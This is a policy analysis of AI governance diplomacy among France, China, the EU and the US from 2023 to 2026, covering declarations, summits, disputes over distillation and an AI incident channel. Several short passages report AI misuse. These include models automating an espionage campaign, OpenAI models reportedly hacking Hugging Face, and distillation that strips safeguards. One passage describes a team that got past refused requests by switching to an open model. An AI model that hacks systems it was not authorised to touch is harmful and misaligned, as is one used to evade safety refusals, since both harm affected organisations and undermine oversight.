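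The French-Chinese declaration on AI governance has ten points and builds on a general joint statement that the two countries' presidents issued in April 2023, according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024). The two governments began by recognising that AI was important for development and innovation and carried risks, some of which already existed. They promised "effective measures" against these risks but did not say what the measures would be.

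France and China also agreed to promote AI's "development and security", as Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) put it. Agence Europe's *France and China want to continue their cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) translated the same phrase as "development and safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both meanings, so each government could read the promise as it preferred.

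Most of the specific risks are familiar from internet regulation. France and China wanted to protect personal data, the rights of people who use AI, and the rights of people whose work AI systems use. French publishers and artists care about the last of these because they worry that developers train models on their work without permission. The two countries also agreed to help other states, especially developing countries, defend themselves against cyber threats, including those related to AI. Neither Xinhua nor Global Times reports any clause on loss of human control, biological weapons, military use or the testing of advanced models.

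The two governments agreed that global rules for AI should be flexible because the technology changes quickly. They supported "interoperability" between countries' rules, which would make it easier for a company to comply with several sets at once. They wanted this work to build on the UN's existing efforts, and they said international cooperation should respect both sovereignty, which China usually emphasises, and fundamental rights, which European governments usually emphasise.

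"Openness" in the declaration seems to mean that all countries should be able to take part. The two sides called for a "comprehensive and inclusive dialogue" and promised to narrow the digital divide and improve developing countries' AI capabilities. In debates about AI, openness often means releasing models for anyone to download, but the published summaries include no position on whether developers should do this.

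France and China promised very little in the declaration, and attendance at events was the only promise that outsiders could easily check. China said it was willing to take part in France's 2025 AI summit and the preparations for it, and it invited France to a high-level meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who helped to draft the declaration, was more positive. Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance* reports him as saying that it showed the two countries agreed on ethics, safety and governance "at a fundamental level", and that it would lead to practical cooperation. The declaration was also diplomatically useful to Beijing. Experts quoted in Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance* (2024) called it a model for China's relations with other European countries,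 and the newspaper reported that some saw it as a challenge to American dominance in AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva eight days after the declaration and issued no joint text.

### China at the Paris summit

Macron wanted broad attendance at his AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, and he prepared for it with other bilateral texts. In September 2024, he and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, issued a declaration that based their cooperation on AI on "shared values" (Government of Canada, 2024). France could not easily claim to share values with China, and the UN provided a more neutral basis for cooperation.

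Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reported that China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special representative. Zhang also met Macron. He belonged to the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials who lead the Communist Party, and so greatly outranked the vice minister China had sent to Bletchley Park.

RTHK (2025) reported that China and about 60 other countries signed the summit's final statement. They wanted AI to be "human rights based", safe, secure and trustworthy. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they also endorsed open AI models "in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves each government free to restrict such models at home.

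France obtained what it had asked for. It is unclear how much the 2024 declaration contributed, because China had its own reasons to attend a summit that emphasised development and wide participation. The statement's value for AI safety was also limited, since it did not commit China to test any model or to share results with other governments.

China used the Paris AI Action Summit to explain how it organised its work on AI safety. Foreign experts had asked why it had no AI safety institute. According to Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said at a side event that China had set up a research network on AI development and safety as a counterpart, with government support. She said China had chosen a network so that the many ministries, institutions and companies working on the subject could all take part. The network gave foreign institutes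 a body to contact, though its many members might find it harder than a single institute to agree to a joint test.

Anne Bouverot, French President Macron's special envoy for AI, spoke of "an urgent need" for global action at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. She also met Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu to discuss cooperation on AI, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported no new agreement in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with French President's Special Envoy* (2025).

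Despite this goodwill, France and China were in a dispute over trade. In October 2024 France voted for EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and within days China imposed provisional duties on European brandy. The dispute did not stop China from cooperating on AI when Zhang went to Paris four months later, though that cooperation only involved attending a summit and signing a general statement.

### Macron's visit of December 2025

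Macron visited China from 3 to 5 December 2025, and he and Xi Jinping issued a statement on global governance. The version published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement Between the People’s Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025), cites the 2024 AI declaration in its introduction as one of three earlier texts it builds on. Its five numbered points deal with the UN, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the world economy, and none of them mentions AI.

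Xi again presented AI as a commercial opportunity. He mentioned it alongside biotechnology, digital services and renewable energy, called for wider market access and warned against protectionism, according to MLex's *China, France eye closer cooperation on digital trade, new energy, AI* (2025).

The economy had become more urgent for Macron. France was about to take over the presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and he wanted China to help reduce imbalances in the world economy. In their joint statement, France and China said they were ready for "inclusive dialogues" on economic problems and supported an open and non-discriminatory trading system. They announced no change to the duties on cars or brandy. Shortly after the trip, Macron warned that Europe might have to impose more tariffs if China did not reduce its trade surplus.

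The governance statement also omits climate, but France and China had already published a separate text on it that March, the French Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement between the people’s Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025). The working group on climate and the environment, which first met in May 2026, gave officials regular meetings in which to continue that work. France and China have not announced a similar group for AI, so the 2024 declaration depends on occasional meetings between envoys.

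### The EU's digital dialogue, September 2023

Von der Leyen had travelled to Beijing with Macron in April 2023. While he negotiated the joint statement that preceded the AI declaration, she announced that the EU and China would resume their High-level Digital Dialogue, which had met only once, in September 2020.

Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, and Zhang Guoqing, who would later represent Xi in Paris, chaired the second meeting in Beijing on 18 September 2023. The timing was difficult because von der Leyen had announced the investigation into Chinese electric cars five days earlier. VOA (2023) mentioned that dispute in the first sentence of its report.

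Jourová spoke about AI more bluntly than France and China did in their declaration eight months later. She said the "extreme risks" of AI's rapid growth required effective global governance, and raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs. According to ANSA (2023), she thought dialogue was still necessary because of China's importance, "despite our approaches being far apart". The EU and China agreed to contribute to the UN secretary-general's plans for an advisory body on AI.

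The European Commission said it had presented its draft AI law and stressed respect for human rights. It also complained that Chinese law made it hard for European companies to use their own industrial data. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses high-level opening up in digital area* (2023) mentions AI only as one item in a list of subjects. It mentions neither extreme risks nor Xinjiang, and it quotes Jourová only on the good prospects for cooperation.

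The most concrete result was a plan to make products sold online safer. European officials and Chinese customs would quickly exchange information about dangerous goods and hold regular workshops. They could in principle have designed something similar for faulty AI systems, but a model can reach users over the internet without passing through customs.

Jourová continued the discussion the next day with scholars at Tsinghua University (Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance, 2023). The two governments also agreed to restart a lower-level dialogue on information technology, which had not met since 2020. The dialogue would have given them a regular place to talk about AI, but without political leaders to press for results.

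### The summit of July 2025

EU and Chinese leaders met in Beijing on 24 July 2025. The EU's account, EEAS's *25th EU-China summit* (2025), does not mention AI. Much of it concerns trade. The EU had a €305 billion deficit in goods trade with China and objected to Chinese restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in motors and electronics. It also asked China to end what it considered retaliation against European brandy, pork and dairy products. On digital matters, it complained about unclear data rules, limited access for European companies, and hacking that it had traced to China.

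The Chinese account does mention AI, but only in a single clause. Xi said China was ready for "policy communication and practical cooperation" with the EU on AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Meets with President of the European Council António Costa* (2025). He did not mention risks or propose a meeting. The ministry's version of the Europeans' reply mentions climate change but not AI. Although Xi said little about AI at the summit, Beijing announced the same day that Premier Li Qiang would open the Shanghai AI conference two days later, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier co-chairs 25th China-EU Summit with EU leaders* (2025).

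The leaders' only joint text was EEAS's *Joint EU-China press statement on climate* (2025). In it, they reaffirmed the Paris Agreement and promised more cooperation on methane, carbon markets and clean technology. Each side also promised to submit its 2035 climate target, covering all sectors and greenhouse gases, before the UN conference in Brazil that November.

In *EU and China promise joint leadership on climate amid ‘turbulent’ geopolitics*, Weise and Mathiesen (2025) found no concrete promises in the statement and noted that it did not carry the leaders' names. The first point is slightly harsh, because both sides promised to submit targets by a deadline and met it with only days to spare. But both had already planned to set such targets under the Paris Agreement, so the statement added a little pressure but no new commitment.

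### Trade talks in 2026

Trade took up even more of the EU's formal talks with China in 2026. Semafor reported that Europeans were alarmed by a surge in Chinese exports, which analysts had named "China Shock 2.0". In June, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič and Chinese Commerce Minister Wang Wentao met in Brussels and chose four subjects for negotiation: the balance of trade and investment, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the WTO. Romano, in *Trade*, called the result the first joint statement the two sides had signed since 2019, evidently not counting the climate statement, which was unsigned.

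The ministers met again in Beijing on 8 and 9 October and agreed on 16 points. They reached an understanding on hybrid cars and agreed to explore lower tariffs on some goods. Xinhua's *China, EU agree to keep bilateral trade ties stable* (2026) reported that China would keep a faster procedure for licensing rare earth exports to Europe, and that the EU would help to resolve important licensing cases for goods with both civilian and military uses. Global Times' *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* (2026) reported that they would continue to consider offers from individual companies to sell electric cars at agreed prices. Neither account mentions AI.

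Unlike the AI contacts, the trade talks have deadlines. The ministers planned a video meeting for January 2027 and another round in March. In China Daily's *China, EU talks keep trade ties stable* (2026), Jens Eskelund, head of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, welcomed the "clear deadlines to track progress". Reports of the talks do not mention a leaders' summit or a third High-level Digital Dialogue in 2026.

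Officials had some less formal contact on digital policy. The EU's delegation in Beijing hosted a conference in May 2026 that covered digital governance, among other topics, according to EEAS's *EU Delegation to China hosts second conference on EU-China relations in Beijing* (2026). EEAS's *Agenda* (2026) lists a Commission official responsible for international digital policy on the same panel as a researcher from a Chinese government institute. They could compare views there, but a conference panel has no power to make agreements.

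### Why France could sign and the EU did not

The EU negotiates trade policy for all its members, so Macron could not have settled the electric car dispute with Xi. But each member keeps its own foreign policy, so the two presidents were free to issue a non-binding declaration on AI. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission could not sign even a non-binding arrangement with another country without the approval of the Council, which represents the member governments. A Commission text on AI with China would therefore have needed support from governments with very different views of Beijing.

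These rules also applied to the climate statement, but agreeing on climate was much easier. The EU and its members have negotiated together at the UN for decades and submit a joint emissions target, so a statement with China could repeat positions they had all already accepted. They had fewer agreed positions to draw on for AI. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), EU leaders first discussed AI in depth in Dublin in November 2026, sixteen months after the Beijing summit.

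France and the EU shared many trade grievances, but France could leave much of the argument to Brussels. In Paris in May 2024, for example, von der Leyen could press Xi on subsidies while Macron signed texts on oceans, wine and AI. In Beijing in 2025, the EU's leaders had no one else to raise the complaints for them. They also had reason to be careful about Xi's offer of "practical cooperation" on AI, because it could have meant sharing technology with a competitor they accused of distorting trade.

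The EU's AI Act was a further obstacle. It received final approval two weeks after Xi's visit to Paris. It bans some uses of AI, such as the "social scoring" of citizens, and restricts police use of live facial recognition. When the Commission explains the law to Chinese officials, as Jourová did in 2023, it is also implicitly criticizing some uses of AI in China. Promising "flexibility", as the French declaration did, might have suggested that the EU was willing to bargain over rules it had just adopted. The word was easier for Macron to accept because his government had opposed strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, partly to protect French developers.

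The law also reduces the EU's need for a promise from China. Since August 2025, developers anywhere in the world that offer the most capable models in the EU have had to assess them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. The Commission can therefore require information from a Chinese company without an agreement with Beijing. But the law does not cover military systems or models that a company does not offer in the EU, so the EU would still need to talk to the Chinese government about those.

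The EU could still sign a text on AI with China, as it had with the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Paris summit statement in 2025. In a large group, it could endorse general principles without seeming to reward Beijing during a trade dispute. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, called in Dublin for international cooperation on AI governance and said the leaders would return to the subject in February 2027, a month before the next round of trade talks with China.

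## How AI returned to US-China talks, October 2025 to early September 2026

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI again, two years after the Geneva dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement in a television interview on 14 May, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed it on 19 May when a reporter asked. It is not in the White House's fact sheet on the summit or in the accounts that two Chinese ministries published around the same time.

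### The truce agreed in Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after months of rising tariffs and export controls. China had announced broad new controls on rare earths three weeks earlier, and the United States had extended its own controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. Both governments then suspended these measures until November 2026.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out the rest of the trade truce. China would license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It would buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. The United States cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by 10 percentage points and kept larger increases suspended until 10 November 2026.

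The American fact sheet does not mention AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025) that Xi saw "good potential" for cooperation on illegal immigration and telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases. He did not call AI a risk, and the ministry recorded no reply from Trump on the subject.

The truce left existing American limits on AI chips in place but made new ones less likely for a while. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, describes the Busan truce as a pledge by each side to avoid anything the other would see as a major escalation. In January 2026 the US government went further and approved exports of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China.

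### What changed by the spring of 2026

According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), Anthropic accused Beijing in November 2025 of using Anthropic's Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic later gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The US National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was among those testing it.

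Chinese officials at first suspected that Mythos was American hype, or a pretext for denying technology to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told DigiChina that they then began to worry that American firms could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed. Mythos therefore gave Beijing a practical reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication.

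The Trump administration was changing its position too. After more than a year of denouncing AI regulation, it spent a month arguing over how to regulate the release of the newest models, according to Axios.

The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* recounts that several Chinese experts had publicly called for talks. At the World Economic Forum in January, Zhao Hai, of a state research institute, asked for official talks to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Just before the summit, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, named AI safety and climate change as challenges the two countries shared.

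Some former American officials also wanted talks, but with reservations. Melanie Hart, formerly of the State Department, told reporters that AI was dangerous enough to justify engaging with China, but that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly "to gather information about the United States". She said she would judge China's seriousness by whether it sent technical experts.

American companies' main demands of Washington were about markets and intellectual property, and there is little sign that the push for an AI safety dialogue came from them. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained since early 2026 that Chinese firms were copying their models. Nvidia had American permission to sell the H200 but was waiting for China to settle its import requirements, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, travelled with Trump.

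In early May the Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering formal talks and that Bessent would probably lead the American side. Beijing had not chosen a counterpart, according to *US and China consider official talks on artificial intelligence*. On 10 May an American official told reporters that Washington wanted to "open up a conversation" and see whether the two countries should establish a channel. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that the two sides were discussing arrangements for Trump's visit, according to Fudan University. American media reported that the planned topics were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, but neither government confirmed this (The Wire China).

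### Trade and stability in Beijing

Trump and Xi held talks on 14 and 15 May. Just beforehand, their trade negotiators met in South Korea and agreed to set up two bodies. The Board of Trade will deal with goods that neither side considers sensitive. The governments agreed in principle to use it to discuss tariff cuts on at least $30 billion of goods on each side, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry elaborates on outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade consultations* (2026). The Board of Investment is a forum for investment disputes.

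Trivium China's *Beijing, Washington release Xi-Trump summit trade outcomes* (2026) suggested that the trade and investment boards could be the summit's most important result, because officials could use the trade board to settle problems without involving the presidents. AI got no comparable body. Bessent, the expected American lead on AI, was also to chair the Board of Investment. Cory Combs, an analyst at Trivium, thinks this will give the Treasury more influence over which technologies are considered too sensitive for Chinese investment. AI is plainly one of them, so Bessent would be helping to keep Chinese investment out of AI while also discussing its dangers with China.

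The boards took time to set up. On 25 June, China's commerce ministry was still promising "further consultations" on tariffs, according to its *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference June 25, 2026* (2026).

Trump announced that China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft as well as the farm goods. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubted that such promises would lead to many purchases, since China had not met the purchase targets it accepted in 2020. However, *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026) reports that China kept a more recent promise, to buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025.

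The presidents did not extend the truce. Bessent said afterwards that the United States was "not in a rush", while the Chinese commerce ministry said an extension was in both countries' interest. Any AI talks that autumn would therefore take place as a trade deadline approached.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about the H200 chip. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed export controls on chips. Both statements can be true, because the United States had already approved H200 sales and Beijing was holding them up. Lee attributes the delay to a debate inside China over whether buying the chips would deepen its dependence on American technology. Washington could not offer access to this chip, at least, in return for cooperation on safety, because China was not sure it wanted the chip.

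Xi also persuaded Trump to adopt a new description of the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither nuclear power has a reason to strike first. Xi defined it much more broadly, as cooperation as the "mainstay", competition within limits, manageable differences, and peace that both countries could expect.

The Trump administration adopted the phrase but added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) found it unclear whether Washington had in effect agreed to hold off on new tariffs and export controls. A Chinese state think tank named AI as an area where the two countries should build this stability. But Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that stability also required respect for each other's "right to development", which Beijing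 could easily use to argue against chip controls.

### What each government wrote down

The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), on 14 May. Wang gave a longer account the next evening in the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). On 16 May China's commerce ministry listed five results in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the Preliminary Outcomes*. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May.

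| Subject | White House | Chinese ministries |
|---|---|---|
| The two boards | The "cornerstone" of the agreement | Agreed, with the Board of Trade to discuss tariff cuts |
| Tariffs | Not mentioned | Cuts "on an equivalent scale", agreed in principle |
| Aircraft | China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeings | A purchase of unstated size, with American guarantees of engines and parts |
| Farm goods | At least $17 billion a year until 2028 | More trade in both directions, with no figure |
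| Beef and poultry | China restored access for American producers | China will work on American concerns, and the United States on Chinese complaints about dairy, seafood and potted plants |
| Rare earths | China will address American concerns about shortages | Not mentioned |
| Taiwan | Not mentioned | "The most important issue" in the relationship |
| Iran | It must not have a nuclear weapon | The United States and Iran should keep negotiating |
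| North Korea | A shared goal of removing its nuclear weapons | An exchange of views on the Korean Peninsula |
| AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Most of the differences reflect what each government wanted to show its own public. The White House gave numbers for American exports, while China presented each concession as matched by one from the other side. China's commerce ministry discussed rare earths on 20 May, but said only that it was still reviewing licence applications.

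AI's absence is harder to explain. Xi said the two countries should expand exchanges in six fields, including health, tourism and law enforcement, and Wang repeated all six the next day. AI was not among them, although Xi had mentioned it in Busan.

Bessent made the first announcement, telling CNBC (2026) in Beijing on 14 May that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a "protocol" on best practices. Trump was vaguer the next day, telling reporters on his flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked which ones, he answered "standard guardrails" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026)).

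The clearest official record is a transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). CCTV asked about reports that the presidents had discussed AI, and Guo replied that they had held "constructive exchanges" and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". CCTV is China's state broadcaster, so the ministry may well have wanted the question asked.

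Guo gave no date, agenda or participants. After the Woodside summit in 2023, both governments had at least mentioned AI talks in their readouts. In 2026 the evidence of a dialogue was an interview with a US cabinet member, a remark by Trump and a Chinese spokesperson's answer. The two governments may not have settled what the dialogue was for.

### What each side said it wanted

Bessent wanted to "make sure nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists, "don't get a hold of these models". He also told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said Washington would start from "US best practices, US values" and "then roll those out to the world" (Newswav, *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*).

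Guo set out broader aims, saying the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" for the "common welfare of the international community". Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested that the two countries hold a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off".

Bessent's plan was likely to meet resistance. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone. She was willing to discuss incident reports, test methods and cyberattacks if the two sides met as equals.

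The US and China could discuss keeping dangerous models from criminals without accusing each other of anything, but a strict rule may be hard to agree on. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, so the rule would limit what Chinese companies could publish. American companies that keep their models on their own servers would have less to change.

Each side also thought the other was negotiating from weakness. Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

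### A summer without a meeting

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest, but they had not begun by then. On 21 July, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) cited five people who expected a meeting shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Triolo thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable systems).

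Meanwhile, both governments were considering their own restrictions. The Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to shut off two of its newest models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. The administration was also considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, such as Kimi K3. Chinese authorities were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to their most capable models, according to Quartz (2026). Such limits could serve safety or, equally, protect a commercial lead.

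On 4 September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the talks would take place in mid-September and deal only with AI. A spokesperson for the US Treasury, whose secretary was supposed to lead the talks, said no meeting was planned.

### China's new organisation

On 16 July, while Washington and Beijing were still trying to set a date, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Wang signed the founding agreement for China. Twenty-nine countries became founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela.

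Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and they had not yet settled who would lead the organisation, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

China describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the UN Charter and promotes AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, ten days after the UN opened its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Foreign Ministry's summary of the agreement mentions no power to test models or investigate accidents. At the World AI Conference that week, Xi presented China as the leading supporter of open-source AI and offered training to developing countries.

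Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the organisation as part of a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. It competed with Bessent's idea of spreading American practices around the world. China now had a forum in one of its own cities to promote its preferred rules, so it depended less on reaching agreement with Washington. This could give American officials a reason to talk to China directly about advanced models, because an organisation whose members mostly do not build them could do little to control them.

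### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to a stronger AI model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The new model may lack the original's safeguards, so distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

American suspicions went back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly connected to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026 American developers published evidence of distillation on a much larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic blamed DeepSeek and other Chinese firms, and Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini model.

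The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, three weeks before Trump went to Beijing. In a memo, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying. He argued that the copied models' abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting the practice (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Guo called the claims "utterly groundless" the next day, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). The presidents still agreed to the AI dialogue at the summit.

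In July senior American officials said they would investigate Chinese AI companies and might impose sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce called this "AI hegemonism" in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement*. It pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. It also asked Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI.

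In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. They thought it had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered it.

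China's commerce ministry responded the next day, calling distillation a "common practice" and a "neutral technical method" and saying that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). Developers around the world do use the technique, but the comparison between American and Chinese companies is not quite fair. Chinese firms publish their open models for others to use, whereas the American companies keep theirs closed and restrict what customers may do with them. The ministry dismissed those restrictions as unfair terms.

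The ministry threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to hold "constructive and professional" discussions through the AI dialogue. In 2022 Beijing had suspended climate talks over Taiwan, but this time it kept its offer of talks open even though the dispute was about AI itself. It had good reason to, because Xi was due at the White House in fifteen days and the truce would expire in two months.

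## The Washington summit of September 2026 and the AI incident channel

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel. Each government mentioned it in one sentence in its list of results from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Neither sentence specifies what counts as an incident, who sends a warning, or what the other side must do when it receives one.

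### New York, 20 September

The idea of an AI incident channel became public four days before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and his trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, JPMorgan lent them its headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown. Their teams continued the talks on Monday.

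Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He told reporters it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers, and described the idea as a means of communication, not a treaty. Stanciuc, citing an earlier Nikkei report, adds that the Americans had also intended to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

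Greer said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the talks. The United States had also ruled out the subject before the 2024 Geneva meeting, but the Chinese delegation raised it there.

China did not respond publicly to Bessent's proposal. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. The official Chinese account, which China Daily carried, has one sentence on AI and does not mention a warning system. Bessent did not have final approval from his own side either. Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, that Trump had not yet decided. The two governments announced the channel five days later. Unless they had worked on it privately over the summer, they had little time to negotiate details.

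### A "first" dialogue, two years after Geneva

On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The mechanism is the series of trade talks led by He Lifeng and Bessent, and the New York talks were its eighth round. He Yadong's statement was accurate because the Chinese Foreign Ministry and the White House's national security staff, not the trade negotiators, had run the earlier AI talks in Geneva. Some news reports left out the qualification and called the New York talks the two countries' first AI dialogue.

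The ministry did not explain why it restarted the count. It may only have been describing the talks it is responsible for. A fresh start also suited both governments, since Trump's team had shown little interest in continuing Biden's dialogue and China had gained nothing it wanted from the Geneva talks. In their lists of results, both governments wrote that they were establishing an AI dialogue and gave a date for the "next" exchange, so they evidently regarded New York as the first.

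The new leaders are much more senior than the Geneva chairs, since Bessent is a cabinet member and He a vice premier. However, neither man's staff tests AI models or defends computer networks, so they depend on other agencies to tell them what has happened and whether it is serious. They also negotiate with each other on trade. In the week of the summit, Bessent was pressing China to buy more American farm goods, and American officials were complaining about deliveries of rare earths. This gives both men a reason not to risk disrupting those talks by reporting an embarrassing accident or accusing the other side of hiding one.

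### The Security Council, 23 September

On the day Xi arrived in the United States, the heads of two American AI companies asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that "no nation can manage this alone". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

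Amodei put alerts last, whereas Bessent had proposed to start with them. A government can trust a warning more if it can check it, which favors Amodei's order. But verification could take years to negotiate, and an accident could happen in the meantime.

The council also heard about a real incident from that summer, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his team had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. He argued that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself.

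Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as criticism of American chip controls, which Xi wanted Trump to loosen. Pakistan is a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July.

### The White House, 24 September

Trump had told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he wrote online that "super intelligence" would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

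The DOJ is the US Department of Justice, so Trump apparently meant that prosecutors could deal with misuse under existing law. That could work against a criminal in the United States, but it would do little about an attacker whom American police cannot reach or an accident in which nobody broke the law. In May, on his way home from Beijing, Trump had spoken more favourably of "standard guardrails".

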